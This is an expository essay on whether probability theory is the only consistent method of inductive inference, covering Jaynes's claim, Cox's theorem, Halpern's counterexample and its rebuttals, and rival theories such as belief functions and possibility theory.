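# Whether probability theory is the only consistent method of inductive inference

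## What the uniqueness claim says

Inductive inference is reasoning from evidence to conclusions that the evidence does not guarantee. In a valid deduction, true premises make the conclusion certain, but the conclusion contains nothing that was not already in the premises. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called induction "ampliative" because it adds to what we know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* points out that even the best inductive methods, applied to all the available evidence, can still lead to error. Jaynes (2003) gives an example in *Probability Theory*. If it is going to rain by ten o'clock, the sky will cloud over first. Clouds at a quarter to ten do not prove that rain is coming, but they make it more plausible, and darker clouds make it more plausible still.

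Philosophers since David Hume have asked what justifies inductive inference. A related question is whether there is only one right way to do it. Many Bayesians think that probability theory is the only consistent method, and that any other method either agrees with it or breaks some rule that every reasoner should accept.

### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences obey the axioms of probability, of which there are three in the simplest version:

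- No credence is negative.
- A proposition that is true in every possible case has credence 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences.

It follows that the credences in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1.

These axioms govern credences at a single time. Bayesians add a rule called conditioning for how credences should change over time. When a person learns E and nothing more, their new credence in a hypothesis H should equal their old credence in H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as a procedure with two steps. The person first drops to zero their credence in every possibility that E excludes, then multiplies their credences in the remaining possibilities by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. If one remaining possibility was twice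 as credible as another before the person learned E, it still is afterwards.

An urn holds three balls. Either two are violet and one is green (the mostly-violet hypothesis), or one is violet and two are green (the mostly-green hypothesis). Before seeing any evidence, a person gives each hypothesis a credence of 1/2. These initial credences are called priors. The person then draws one ball without looking into the urn, and it is violet.

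Under each hypothesis, the draw could be any of three balls, so there are six possibilities, each with an initial credence of 1/6. The violet draw excludes three of them, two under the mostly-green hypothesis and one under the mostly-violet. The credence in each of the remaining three rises to 1/3. Two of these belong to the mostly-violet hypothesis, so its new credence, the posterior, is 2/3.

Bayes' rule gives the same result without a list of cases:

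P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior and P(H | E) is the posterior. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The likelihood of a violet draw is 2/3 under the mostly-violet hypothesis and 1/3 under the mostly-green one. The overall probability of drawing violet is the average of these likelihoods weighted by the priors, so P(E) = 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. The posterior of the mostly-violet hypothesis is therefore (2/3 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 2/3.

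If the person puts the ball back, shakes the urn and draws violet again, the posterior of 2/3 serves as the new prior, and the credence rises to 4/5. A green ball on the second draw would have returned it to 1/2. Each violet ball doubles the odds on the mostly-violet hypothesis, and each green ball halves them. The credence also depends on the initial prior, so a person who began at 1/10 would have reached only 2/11, or about 0.18, after one violet draw.

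### The claim and its stronger form

The best-known statement of the uniqueness claim is in the preface to the American physicist Edwin Jaynes's unfinished book on the foundations of probability, which describes the rules of probability as "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference (i.e. plausible reasoning) of any kind". Jaynes took probability to be an extension of logic to cases where information is incomplete, so that any proposition can have a probability. He was arguing against the view, standard in much of twentieth-century statistics, that probability deals only with the frequencies of repeatable random events. On that view it makes no sense to ask for the probability that a particular urn holds mostly violet balls, because it either does or does not.

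The preface qualifies the slogan in two ways. First, it says that only one set of quantitative rules is available if real numbers represent degrees of plausibility. Jaynes based this on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, combined with qualitative conditions on good reasoning that he found in the work of the mathematician George Pólya. Second, Jaynes excludes only rules whose results conflict with probability theory. The claim therefore allows methods that reach the same answers by other means, as counting the six cases did for the urn.

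Others have taken the idea further, holding that a single theory underlies all sound inference. This position is called "strong Bayesianism" or "one-magisterium Bayes". The second name comes from *One-Magisterium Bayes*, a blog essay by the pseudonymous tristanm (2017), which contrasts the position with "tool-boxism", the view that there are many models of good reasoning and that only experience and judgment can choose among them. The critical essay *Against strong bayesianism* describes strong Bayesianism as the philosophical position that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality, and that this ideal should shape how we think about less capable reasoners.

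The uniqueness claim concerns the standard of good reasoning and does not require anyone to compute posteriors constantly. tristanm is happy to use non-Bayesian statistical techniques where they work. In the essay's summary, a Bayesian can be Bayesian about any given thing but need not be Bayesian about everything. tristanm also concedes that finding hypotheses and assigning priors remain major difficulties, but replies that no rival approach has solved them either.

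### Four claims of uniqueness

"Probability theory is the only consistent method" can mean at least four things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The most modest claim is that credences held at one time must obey the axioms of probability. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, quotes Jaynes's sentence and tries to justify it more rigorously. The paper proves that any extension of propositional logic to degrees of plausibility that meets four stated requirements has the structure of probability theory. In *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, a blog post announcing the result, Van Horn presents it as support for strong Bayesianism. Strong Bayesianism goes well beyond the theorem, because a calculus for credences is only part of a method of inference.

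Whether the updating rule is unique is a separate question. Suppose the person at the urn sees the violet ball and raises their credence in the mostly-violet hypothesis from 1/2 to 9/10, and lowers their credence in the other to 1/10. The credences still sum to 1. The person has not broken an axiom at any single moment, so showing that the jump is a mistake, if it is one, requires a principle about how credences should change. *The Justification of Induction* (1992) defends such a principle, arguing that Bayes' rule is the only consistent way to update a probability assignment and that updating any other way is less efficient. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, likewise holds that, given a person's prior credences, there is only one coherent way to revise them when new data arrive. Costa offers this as a way to dissolve Hume's problem, since induction would then require only a commitment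 to coherent revision, not an assumption that nature is uniform.

Both of those works take the prior as given. Bayesians disagree about whether there is also a uniquely correct prior. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add further norms, such as the principle of indifference, which spreads credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. The choice of prior affects whether anyone learns from experience in the usual way at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a researcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. The axioms and conditioning do not settle whether the researcher should become more confident that the next one will be black. Under some coherent priors the credence goes up, and under others it stays the same or falls.

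Physics Today's review of Jaynes's book *Probability Theory* places him in an "objective degree-of-belief" school. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Probability is Subjectively Objective* attributes to him the view that a person's state of partial information allows only one correct prior. On this view, two people can rightly start from different credences only if they have different information.

The most ambitious claim is that probability theory supplies the whole method, including the discovery of hypotheses and the decision to accept them. But Bayes' rule presupposes the hypotheses it is used to compare, as the urn example shows. If the person draws a red ball, which has probability zero under both hypotheses, P(E) is also zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The sensible response is to think of a new hypothesis about the urn, but the formula does not produce one.

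Another difficulty is that people often think of an inductive inference as ending in the acceptance of a belief, such as that the urn is mostly violet, whereas conditioning ends in a probability. Many Bayesians consider the question of how high a probability must be for belief secondary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for the view that we do better to drop the question. Costa keeps acceptance but treats it as a practical policy of acting as if a hypothesis were true, distinct from the degree of belief that the evidence warrants.

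Jaynes's preface goes on to describe a narrower scope for Bayesian methods than his phrase "of any kind" suggests. He writes that they suit well-developed problems, in which the investigator already has a model, a set of hypotheses and prior probabilities. He adds that almost all scientific problems first pass through an exploratory phase in which these are missing, and some never leave it.

### What "consistent" means

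The word "consistent" in the claim is also ambiguous. In logic, a set of statements is consistent if they can all be true together. Credences are not statements, so it is hard to find this kind of contradiction in a set of credences, even one that violates the probability axioms. A person with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation has violated the axioms but has not asserted and denied the same thing. Defenders of uniqueness therefore have to explain what is wrong with holding such credences, and they have done so in different ways.

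Jaynes lists three requirements for consistency. If the reasoner can work out a conclusion in more than one way, every way must give the same result. The reasoner must take all the relevant evidence into account. The reasoner must also assign equivalent plausibilities to equivalent states of knowledge, even if the labels on the propositions differ.

The urn illustrates the requirement about routes. The person can update on the two violet draws one at a time, going from 1/2 to 2/3 to 4/5, or treat them as one piece of evidence with likelihoods of 4/9 and 1/9, which also gives 4/5. The requirement about equivalent states of knowledge constrains the priors. If the person knows nothing that distinguishes the colours, then swapping the words "violet" and "green" turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the state of knowledge unchanged, so each must get 1/2. A subjective Bayesian can accept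 the first requirement and reject the second, although Jaynes uses the same word for both.

Another sense of "consistent" comes from betting. Suppose people with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition will pay up to $75 for a bet that returns $100 if it is true, and that the price they will pay rises and falls in proportion to their credence. The person with credences of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation will then buy $100 bets on both, for $75 and $30. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the person spends $105, collects $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, or a sure loss, and often call credences that avoid it "coherent".

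Statisticians use "consistent" in yet another sense, calling a method consistent if its answers converge on the truth as data accumulate. Conditioning does this in the urn example if the person replaces the ball after each draw, one of the two hypotheses is true, and neither began with a credence of zero. But coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for convergence. Someone who starts with a credence of zero in the mostly-violet hypothesis can obey every axiom, condition correctly and avoid every sure loss, yet never discover that the urn is mostly violet. Someone who has no credences and simply names whichever colour has come up more often will name the right one in the long run.

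### The rivals

The principle of maximum entropy is the competitor most closely related to Bayesian inference, and Jaynes was its leading advocate. American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* (2004), a review of Jaynes's book, explains that of all the probability distributions that agree with what you know, the best is the one that leaves you most uncertain, because it does not imply more than you know. The principle's inputs are constraints, or conditions on the probabilities themselves, such as a fixed average for the rolls of a die. For Jaynes it was a partner to Bayes' rule, to be used when one can list the possible outcomes but has no model of how they arise. It becomes a rival when people use it to change existing credences, which conditioning is meant to do.

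Criteria of simplicity favour the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data about equally well. Applying them requires a definition of simplicity, and proposals include the number of adjustable quantities in a hypothesis and the number of bits needed to write it down. A Bayesian can build the preference for simplicity into the prior, but the probability axioms do not require this.

Inference to the best explanation is the rule that people should believe, or give extra credence to, the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. Someone who thinks the mostly-violet hypothesis explains a violet draw especially well might give it a credence of 3/4, where Bayes' rule gives 2/3. Many Bayesians see no need for this extra credence, and some try to analyze explanatory power in terms of how much the evidence raises credence in a hypothesis.

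The philosopher Karl Popper made a more radical break. He held that science advances by refuting hypotheses, and he valued those with high content, which cover more of the world and so are more likely to be wrong. By the axioms of probability, adding a claim to a hypothesis can never make it more probable. For example, "the urn is mostly violet, and so is every other urn in the building" can't be more probable than "the urn is mostly violet".

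## Deriving probability from rules for plausible reasoning

In 1946, Richard Cox gave a reason why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Statisticians who took probabilities to be frequencies had seen no reason why they should. As Van Horn (2003) explains in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, Cox derived the rules without mentioning frequencies, from properties that people might want any system of plausible reasoning to have. Jaynes later relied on Cox's theorem.

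Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, repeated the derivation, starting from a challenge by the nineteenth-century logician John Venn. Venn doubted that a single set of laws covered all the sources of uncertain belief he had listed, such as induction, testimony, memory and long calculations. Cox replied that these sources share two features, and that those features are enough to determine the rules of probability.

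### Cox's derivation

The notation (A | X) means the plausibility of A to someone whose information is X. At the start, a plausibility is only a real number that is higher for more plausible propositions. Plausibilities need not lie between 0 and 1 or add up in any particular way.

Cox's assumption about negation is that the plausibility of A determines the plausibility of not-A on the same information. In other words, there is some function S such that

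(not-A | X) = S(A | X)

His assumption about conjunction is that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B once we suppose that A is true. So there is some function F such that

(A and B | X) = F[(A | X), (B | A, X)]

Cox illustrates this with the medieval traveller Sir John Mandeville, who wrote that on a clear day people could still see Noah's Ark on Mount Ararat. For this to be probable on Mandeville's word, it must be probable that he was writing from memory and not from imagination and, if he was, that his memory was accurate. Similarly, the final balance on a bank statement becomes less trustworthy as the number of entries grows, since each further sum is another chance of a mistake.

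Van Horn examines whether F should depend on these two plausibilities and no others. The separate plausibilities of A and B are not enough to determine the plausibility of "A and B". When someone tosses a fair coin, heads and tails are equally plausible, but "heads and tails" is impossible, while "heads and heads" is as plausible as heads. Van Horn rules out several other combinations of inputs by similar arguments. Four survive, and he concedes that there is no completely compelling reason to prefer Cox's. Cox's is the simplest, since the other three only add inputs to the same two.

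The next step uses a fact of logic. "A, and also B and C" is the same proposition as "A and B, and also C". Let x be the plausibility of A, y the plausibility of B given A, and z the plausibility of C given both. If we group B with C, the plausibility of the whole conjunction is F(x, F(y, z)). If we group A with B, it is F(F(x, y), z). The proposition is the same, so

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

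Mathematicians call a function with this property associative. Multiplication is associative, but averaging is not. If x and y are 1 and z is 0, averaging y and z first gives a final result of 0.75, while averaging x and y first gives 0.5.

Cox assumed that F is smooth enough to differentiate and solved the equation with calculus. He differentiated it with respect to x and to y and combined the results. They show that the ratio of F's two rates of change must have the form H(x)/H(y), where H is some function of one variable. Integrating this gives

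C × P[F(x, y)] = P(x) × P(y)

for some function P and some constant C. This means that whatever numbers the reasoner began with, we can use P to convert them into new numbers that multiply. To find C, let B be the same proposition as A. Since "A and A" is just A, C turns out to be the converted plausibility of a proposition that the reasoner's information already contains, which is to say certainty. Its value is a convention. People who say they are "95 per cent certain" are using a scale on which C is 100. If C is 1, and P(A | X) now stands for the converted plausibility, the result is the product rule:

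P(A and B | X) = P(A | X) × P(B | A, X)

The probability of A and B together, given X, doesn't depend on their order, so P(A | X) × P(B | A, X) must equal P(B | X) × P(A | B, X). Dividing both sides by P(B | X) gives Bayes' formula.

The remaining step is to find the negation function S. Because not-not-A is the same proposition as A, applying S twice must return the original number, so S(S(x)) = x. This condition is weak, since both 1 − x and (1 − x)/(1 + x) satisfy it. A stronger condition comes from working out the plausibility of "B but not A" in two ways. Suppose that B has plausibility 1/2 and A has plausibility 1/2 given B, so that "A and B" has plausibility 1/4.

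One way is to multiply the plausibility of B by that of not-A given B. The other starts from the proposition that A and B are not both true. The reasoner works out how plausible not-B is on that supposition, applies S to get the plausibility of B, and multiplies. If S(x) is 1 − x, both routes give 1/4. If S(x) is (1 − x)/(1 + x), the direct route gives 1/6 and the other gives 6/35. Cox showed that the routes agree in all cases only if

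x^r + S(x)^r = 1

for some constant r. Taking r to be 1 gives the familiar rule that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. No further assumption is necessary for "or", because "A or B" means that not-A and not-B are not both true. From this Cox obtained the general sum rule: the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus that of B, minus that of "A and B".

### What is unique

Cox made two free choices in the derivation, converting the original numbers with P and setting r to 1. He compared this to measuring the steepness of a stairway as either an angle or the ratio of a step's height to its width, a choice that does not change how steep the stairs are.

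The theorem therefore establishes uniqueness "up to rescaling". If a system of plausibilities meets the requirements, there is a strictly increasing function p, the same for every proposition and every state of information, such that the numbers p(A | X) obey the product and sum rules. Because p is strictly increasing, we can always convert these numbers back to the original plausibilities. Mathematicians call such a system isomorphic to probability theory. Caticha (2009), in *Quantifying Rational Belief*, starts from different premises but reaches a conclusion with the same qualification, that the two rules are the unique consistent representations of "and" and "or" up to "regraduations".

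For instance, someone might report the square of every probability. After one violet draw from the urn, this person would give the mostly-violet hypothesis 4/9 and the mostly-green hypothesis 1/9. These do not add up to 1, but the person ranks all propositions as a Bayesian does, and taking square roots recovers the usual probabilities.

Cox's theorem alone therefore does not show that the person with credences of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation is inconsistent. Raising these numbers to the power 1.09 gives about 0.73 and 0.27, which add up to 1. If the same power also turns all the person's other credences into probabilities, the person is using probability theory on an unusual scale. The sure loss arises because the person treats numbers on that scale as prices for bets. Cox's theorem excludes systems of plausibilities that no single rescaling can turn into probabilities.

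### Halpern's counterexample

The derivation has a gap. The argument from grouping shows that F is associative only when x, y and z are the plausibilities of some A, of some B given A, and of some C given both. But the calculus used in the derivation requires F to be associative over a continuous range, and a reasoner who considers only finitely many possibilities has only finitely many such triples. The mathematician Jeff Paris noticed difficulties of this kind in 1994 and gave a rigorous proof with an added assumption. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern then showed that the gap is real, at a conference in 1996 and in full in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999).

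Halpern's example has twelve weighted possibilities, which we can arrange in four groups of three and label a, b and c within each group. With a single exception, the plausibility of one set of possibilities given another is the same as in ordinary probability theory, which divides the weight of the possibilities in both sets by the weight of the second set.

| Group | Weights of a, b, c | a or b, given the group | a, given a or b | a, given the group |
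|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 (times 10^4) | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 (times 10^8) | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 (times 10^18) | 5/19 | 3/5 | (3 − δ)/19 |

Group 4 is the exception. Whenever the information rules out none of its three members, Halpern shifts a small amount of weight, δ, from a to b. When the information rules out c, the weights of a and b go back to 3 and 2.

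In each row, F must map the values in the third and fourth columns to the value in the fifth. Consider using F to combine 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5. Combining the first two gives 5/19 (group 2), and combining that with 3/5 gives (3 − δ)/19 (group 4). Combining the last two first gives 3/11 (group 1), and combining 11/19 with that gives 3/19 (group 3). The results differ, so F is not associative. But no chain of propositions about the twelve possibilities has the plausibilities 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in succession, so a reasoner who considers only these possibilities never has to combine the three values.

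Halpern proved that no one-to-one rescaling can turn these plausibilities into probabilities that obey the product rule, even though they meet conditions stricter than Cox's. Those conditions are that S(x) is 1 − x, that the plausibilities of exclusive propositions add, and that there is a function F that is infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing for values above zero.

On any fixed information, Halpern's plausibilities satisfy the axioms of probability, but they do not update by conditioning when the information changes. Before the reasoner learns that c in group 4 is false, the plausibilities of a and b are in the ratio of 3 − δ to 2 + δ. Afterwards the ratio is 3 to 2, whereas conditioning would have left it unchanged. Cox's assumptions about negation and conjunction, even with smoothness added, therefore do not exclude such a reasoner.

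The departure from probability theory can be as small as we like, since any sufficiently small δ works. Halpern conjectures that every system satisfying Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to a probabilistic one. He also denies that the result is a reason to abandon probability, which he thinks has many other justifications.

### The assumption that restores the theorem

Paul Snow had already replied to the conference version in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains* (1998), arguing that Cox had made an assumption that defeats the counterexample. Cox's 1946 paper does require the associativity equation to hold for all values. In an email headed *Re: Cox's Theorem* (1999), Halpern said he was embarrassed to admit that Snow was right, but added that it is hard to tell from Cox's papers exactly what Cox assumed.

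Halpern (1999), in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, argues that the correction makes the theorem less persuasive. If F is associative everywhere and has continuous second derivatives, it must be multiplication on some scale, whether or not it has anything to do with belief. Someone who assumes associativity for values that never occur has therefore assumed much of the conclusion. The negation function raises the same difficulty, because Cox also needs the equation between the two routes to "B but not A" to hold for all values. Halpern found that almost no discussions of the theorem mention this requirement.

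Snow (1999), in a message headed *counterexample to cox*, responded that Cox no longer needed the disputed step in his later work. According to Snow, by 1978 Cox treated the rules of probability as relationships among variables, as Pólya had, and explicitly stated the range and density of the values that plausibility could take. Such a rule has to hold for every value the variables can take, so the 1946 assumption became unnecessary. This is a fair defence of the theorem's validity, but Halpern notes that the 1978 version simply requires S(x) to be 1 − x, and he finds the result less compelling for that reason. Snow also does not explain in his reply why a person's plausibilities should range over a continuum.

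Paris had made that requirement explicit. His density assumption is that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, the domain contains a chain of propositions whose successive plausibilities come as close as we like to those numbers. Cox's theorem holds under this assumption and the milder ones that F is continuous and strictly increasing and S is decreasing. Halpern thinks the density assumption is unnatural because no finite domain can satisfy it, and many practical problems involve only finitely many possibilities.

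Halpern describes two ways of applying the theorem to finite problems. One is to make the domain infinite by adding irrelevant propositions, such as the results of an infinite series of coin tosses, so that the density assumption can hold. The other is to require the same functions F and S in every domain, so that a plausibility of 1/2 means the same in a medical problem as in a card game. Density then has to hold only across the collection of domains, each of which can be finite. Halpern considers this second approach perhaps the most reasonable, and thinks it fits the outlook of Cox and Jaynes. This approach still rules out limiting degrees of belief to finitely many values.

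Van Horn's 2003 paper defends the requirement that the same rules apply in every domain. Mathematicians would have made little progress if they had needed new rules of logic for each subject, and a logic of plausible reasoning that works in only one domain is of little value. Van Horn also argues that even a single proposition can take a continuum of plausibilities. Suppose we know only that a point lies on the edge of a right triangle. The plausibility that it lies on the vertical side depends on the triangle's proportions, which can vary continuously.

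The triangle answers the objection about finite domains well, because it shows that a finite list of propositions can go with infinitely many states of information. It is less convincing to someone who wants only a few grades of belief, who would put many different triangles in the same grade. In a further email on the dispute, Halpern said that he was "a fan of probability" but did not find any of the known sets of assumptions particularly compelling.

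### Repeated events and truth assignments

In *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, Terenin and Draper (2015) wanted a version of the theorem that covers both small problems and the infinite spaces of modern statistics. They complain that most of the correct proofs do not apply even to a roll of two fair dice. They keep the assumptions that plausibilities are real numbers and that the plausibility of a conjunction or negation depends on its parts as Cox described. They add a continuity condition, which requires that if a series of ever weaker propositions approaches A, their plausibilities rise towards that of A.

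They require consistency over repeated events instead of density. If the theory applies to some set of possibilities, it must also apply to two copies of that set, and the plausibility of A in one copy and B in the other must come from combining their separate plausibilities. The axiom requires only that the theory be able to describe an independent repetition, not that all repeated events be independent. Draws from the urn, for example, are not independent as long as we don't know what it contains.

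This blocks Halpern's example. With three copies of the twelve possibilities, a reasoner can have different information about each copy, so propositions about the three copies can have plausibilities 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5. The chain that was missing from the original domain now exists, and its two groupings conflict. Copying also fills the gaps between plausibility values. As the number of die rolls grows, the plausibility of rolling a six every time falls towards impossibility, so the plausibility of rolling at least one other number rises towards certainty. Combining such nearly certain propositions gives a series of values that descends in steps as small as we like.

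Terenin and Draper also derive a stronger addition rule that covers infinite lists of mutually exclusive propositions. They acknowledge that the continuity condition behind it has long been controversial. Whether their axiom is more natural than density depends on whether a reasoner with a single finite problem has any reason to imagine independent copies of it. They think the reasoner does, because a true-false logic always lets us consider what would happen if an event were repeated. Halpern could reply that this also extends the domain to propositions the reasoner never cared about.

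Van Horn's later proof drops most of Cox's machinery. The 2017 paper does not assume that plausibilities are numbers, or even that we can compare every pair of them. Nor does it assume that a function F or S exists. The four requirements preserve features of ordinary propositional logic, in which we draw conclusions from premises:

- Replacing a premise or a conclusion with a logically equivalent one does not change the plausibility.
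- Introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation does not change the plausibility of any proposition that does not contain it.
- Adding irrelevant information does not change the plausibility. Information is irrelevant if it is not self-contradictory and has no symbols in common with the premise or the conclusion.
- If, given the premise, A implies B but B does not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

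These requirements also yield specific numbers, which Cox's do not. A truth assignment marks each basic proposition true or false. Van Horn proves that, after rescaling, the plausibility of A given X must be the number of truth assignments that make both A and X true, divided by the number that make X true. If the premise is "p or q", three of the four assignments to p and q make it true, and p is true in two of those, so p has probability 2/3. This is the classical definition of probability, the proportion of possible cases that are favourable, but Van Horn derives it as a theorem. The rule gives the same results for the urn if the premise lists the possible contents and the possible draws, because it then counts the same six cases.

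Such precise results depend on what the premise contains. Suppose each of 101 basic propositions states that a particular raven is black, and the premise is that the first hundred are true. Two truth assignments remain, one for each possible colour of the last raven, so the probability that it is black is still 1/2, and the first hundred ravens provide no evidence about it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had considered and rejected this way of assigning probabilities in his own inductive logic, as Van Horn acknowledges.

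To learn from ravens, the reasoner must add premises that connect one raven to another, much as the hypotheses about the urn connect one draw to the next. Van Horn's theorem fixes a probability for each premise, but the reasoner must choose the premises that describe what they know. The theorem also leaves open whether all kinds of background knowledge can be stated as propositions, since some of it may consist only of loose tendencies for things to go together.

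### One number for each proposition

Several established theories of uncertainty reject a premise of Cox's theorem, most often the premise that a single number can represent how plausible a proposition is. In the theory of imprecise probability, a person's state of belief is a set of probability functions. Someone with little evidence about an urn might have a credence in drawing violet that ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. This person need not consider drawing violet more plausible than a fair coin landing heads, less plausible, or equally plausible.

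The lower end of such a range does not determine the lower end for the negation. If the range for violet is 0.2 to 0.6, the range for not-violet is 0.4 to 0.8, but if the range for violet is 0.2 to 0.9, the range for not-violet is 0.1 to 0.8. So no function S gives the lower end for not-violet from the lower end for violet, and Cox's derivation cannot start without one.

The theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, also drops this premise, but for a different reason. Shafer distinguishes evidence for a proposition from evidence against it. Suppose a witness says the ball was violet, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the witness is reliable. If the witness is unreliable, the testimony is not evidence either way. A belief function then assigns 0.8 to "violet" and 0 to "not violet", because there is no evidence for the latter. The remaining 0.2 is committed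 to neither. Someone with no evidence assigns 0 to both.

Shafer argues that ordinary probabilities cannot represent such ignorance. His example is whether there is life around the star Sirius. If we divide the possibilities into life and no life and treat them equally, the probability of life is 1/2. If we divide them into life, planets without life, and no planets, it is 1/3. In a 2003 paper, Van Horn replies that the two divisions express different information, because someone who lists the three possibilities already knows that life requires planets. Van Horn's later theorem is consistent with this reply, because it gives the two probabilities under different premises. With no premise, "there is life" is true in half of the truth assignments. With the premise that life requires planets, three assignments remain, and there is life in one of them.

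The reply explains why the numbers differ, but it assumes that each state of weak information supports a definite number, which Shafer denies. Van Horn admits that Bayesians have not agreed on how to represent ignorance. Jaynes proposed looking for changes to a problem that would leave a person's state of information the same, then choosing the distribution that those changes do not affect, but many distributions or none may pass this test. Van Horn's remaining arguments are that a single number is the simplest option and that it lets people make decisions by maximizing expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. These are good practical reasons for using probability, but they do not show that using two numbers is inconsistent.

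Snow adds that Cox never meant to make a single probability distribution compulsory, and that many of the popular non-Bayesian theories fit within Cox's notion of reasonable belief. Halpern and Van Horn both considered Cox's intentions irrelevant to whether the argument works. Still, the theorem can be combined naturally with imprecise probability, because each probability function in the set representing a person's beliefs can satisfy Cox's requirements even if the person's overall state of belief does not.

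Van Horn's 2017 theorem does not assume that plausibilities are numbers, but it does not settle the dispute, because its requirement about implication excludes Shafer's treatment of ignorance. "There is life around Sirius" implies "there are planets around Sirius", but not the reverse, so the theorem requires the existence of life to be strictly less plausible. Shafer's treatment lets someone with no evidence assign 0 to both, which violates this requirement. Shafer's supporters can reject the requirement by arguing that one proposition can be logically stronger than another without any difference in the evidence for them.

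### Classical logic

Cox also assumes classical logic, in which every proposition is either true or false. In *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem*, Colyvan (2004) concludes that, because of this assumption, the theorem does not support the thesis that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, the principle that "A or not-A" is always true. If some subject calls for a logic without this law, the theorem does not establish how we should reason about that subject.

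In intuitionistic logic, for example, asserting a proposition requires something like a proof of it. A conjecture and its negation may both lack proofs, so "A or not-A" is not a law, and not-not-A does not in general imply A. Cox's derivation therefore fails at the equation S(S(x)) = x, which depends on not-not-A and A being the same proposition. The philosopher Brian Weatherson has developed a version of probability theory for this logic. In it, the credences in a proposition and its negation can add to less than 1, as with belief functions, but the general rule relating "and" and "or" still holds.

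Vague language is another reason people give for departing from classical logic. "Jim is tall" may seem partly true if Jim is just under six feet. Van Horn's 2003 paper distinguishes vagueness from uncertainty. After seeing Jim seated, we may be unsure whether he is over six feet, but the proposition is definitely true or false. For vague statements, Van Horn suggests reasoning about a related proposition that is not vague, such as "Mary said that Jim is tall". This protects Cox's theorem by limiting what it covers. Van Horn's later proof has a similar limit, since it does not try to cover intuitionistic logic. Colyvan's objection has force against Jaynes's phrase "of any kind", but not against Cox's theorem as a result about definite propositions.

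### Products and minimums

Possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade helped to develop, combines propositions differently. It gives each proposition a degree of possibility and a degree of necessity. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B, and the necessity of "A and B" is the smaller of their necessities. Dubois and Prade say that both numbers are needed to describe a person's uncertainty about a proposition, so the theory also departs from the premise that a single number is enough. Taking a minimum is a problem for Cox's theorem even when each proposition has only one number.

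A person might recognize only three grades of plausibility: certain (1), open (1/2) and impossible (0). A proposition is certain if the information implies it, impossible if the information excludes it, and open otherwise. This system satisfies both of Cox's basic assumptions, because the grade of not-A is 1 minus the grade of A, and the grade of "A and B" is the smaller of the grades of A and of B given A. The minimum is also associative, so the step that failed in Halpern's example succeeds here.

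However, these grades can't be rescaled into probabilities. Before a die is rolled, it is open whether the number will be even and whether it will be a six. If the number is even, it is still open whether it will be a six. The product rule would therefore require the number for "open" to equal its own square. Only 0 and 1 do, and they already stand for impossible and certain.

To exclude this person, we have to require F to be strictly increasing, so that making either input more plausible always makes the conjunction more plausible. Van Horn reports that if F is only required never to decrease, the minimum satisfies the remaining requirements. Cox in effect excluded the minimum by requiring F to be twice differentiable, since the minimum has a sharp corner where its two inputs are equal. But that is a technical condition, and it gives no reason why the minimum is a bad way to reason. Van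 Horn's 2017 requirement about implication excludes the three grades directly, because "six" implies "even" but both are graded "open".

Cox's example of the bank statement offers a better reason for strictness. Suppose a calculation has a hundred steps, each with a probability of 0.99 of being right given that the earlier ones are. The product rule gives the whole calculation a probability of about 0.37 of being right, while the minimum rule gives 0.99 however many steps we add. If the numbers are supposed to reflect the risk of error, the minimum rule does not reflect how small risks accumulate. But if the numbers only sort propositions into a few rough grades, it may not be meaningful to ask how much risk has accumulated. Van Horn acknowledges that strictness matches many people's intuitions but not everyone's.

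### The reach of an axiomatic derivation

Anyone who accepts all the premises of a valid Cox-style theorem can't consistently reject probability theory for the propositions it covers. Terenin and Draper go further and say that accepting the premises leaves no uncertainty about which system of reasoning to use. But rejecting a premise need not lead to a contradiction. Belief functions and possibility theory have well-defined rules of their own. To show that they are defective rather than just different, a Bayesian must defend the premises on other grounds.

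A derivation is still useful in such a dispute because it shows what each side has to give up. People who use the minimum rule must accept that lengthening a chain of doubtful steps need not reduce its plausibility. People who want a separate measure of the evidence against a proposition must give up a fixed relation between the plausibility of a proposition and that of its negation. Bayesians must assign a definite number even when there is hardly any evidence. Cox's theorem does not determine that number, so the choice of priors remains open.

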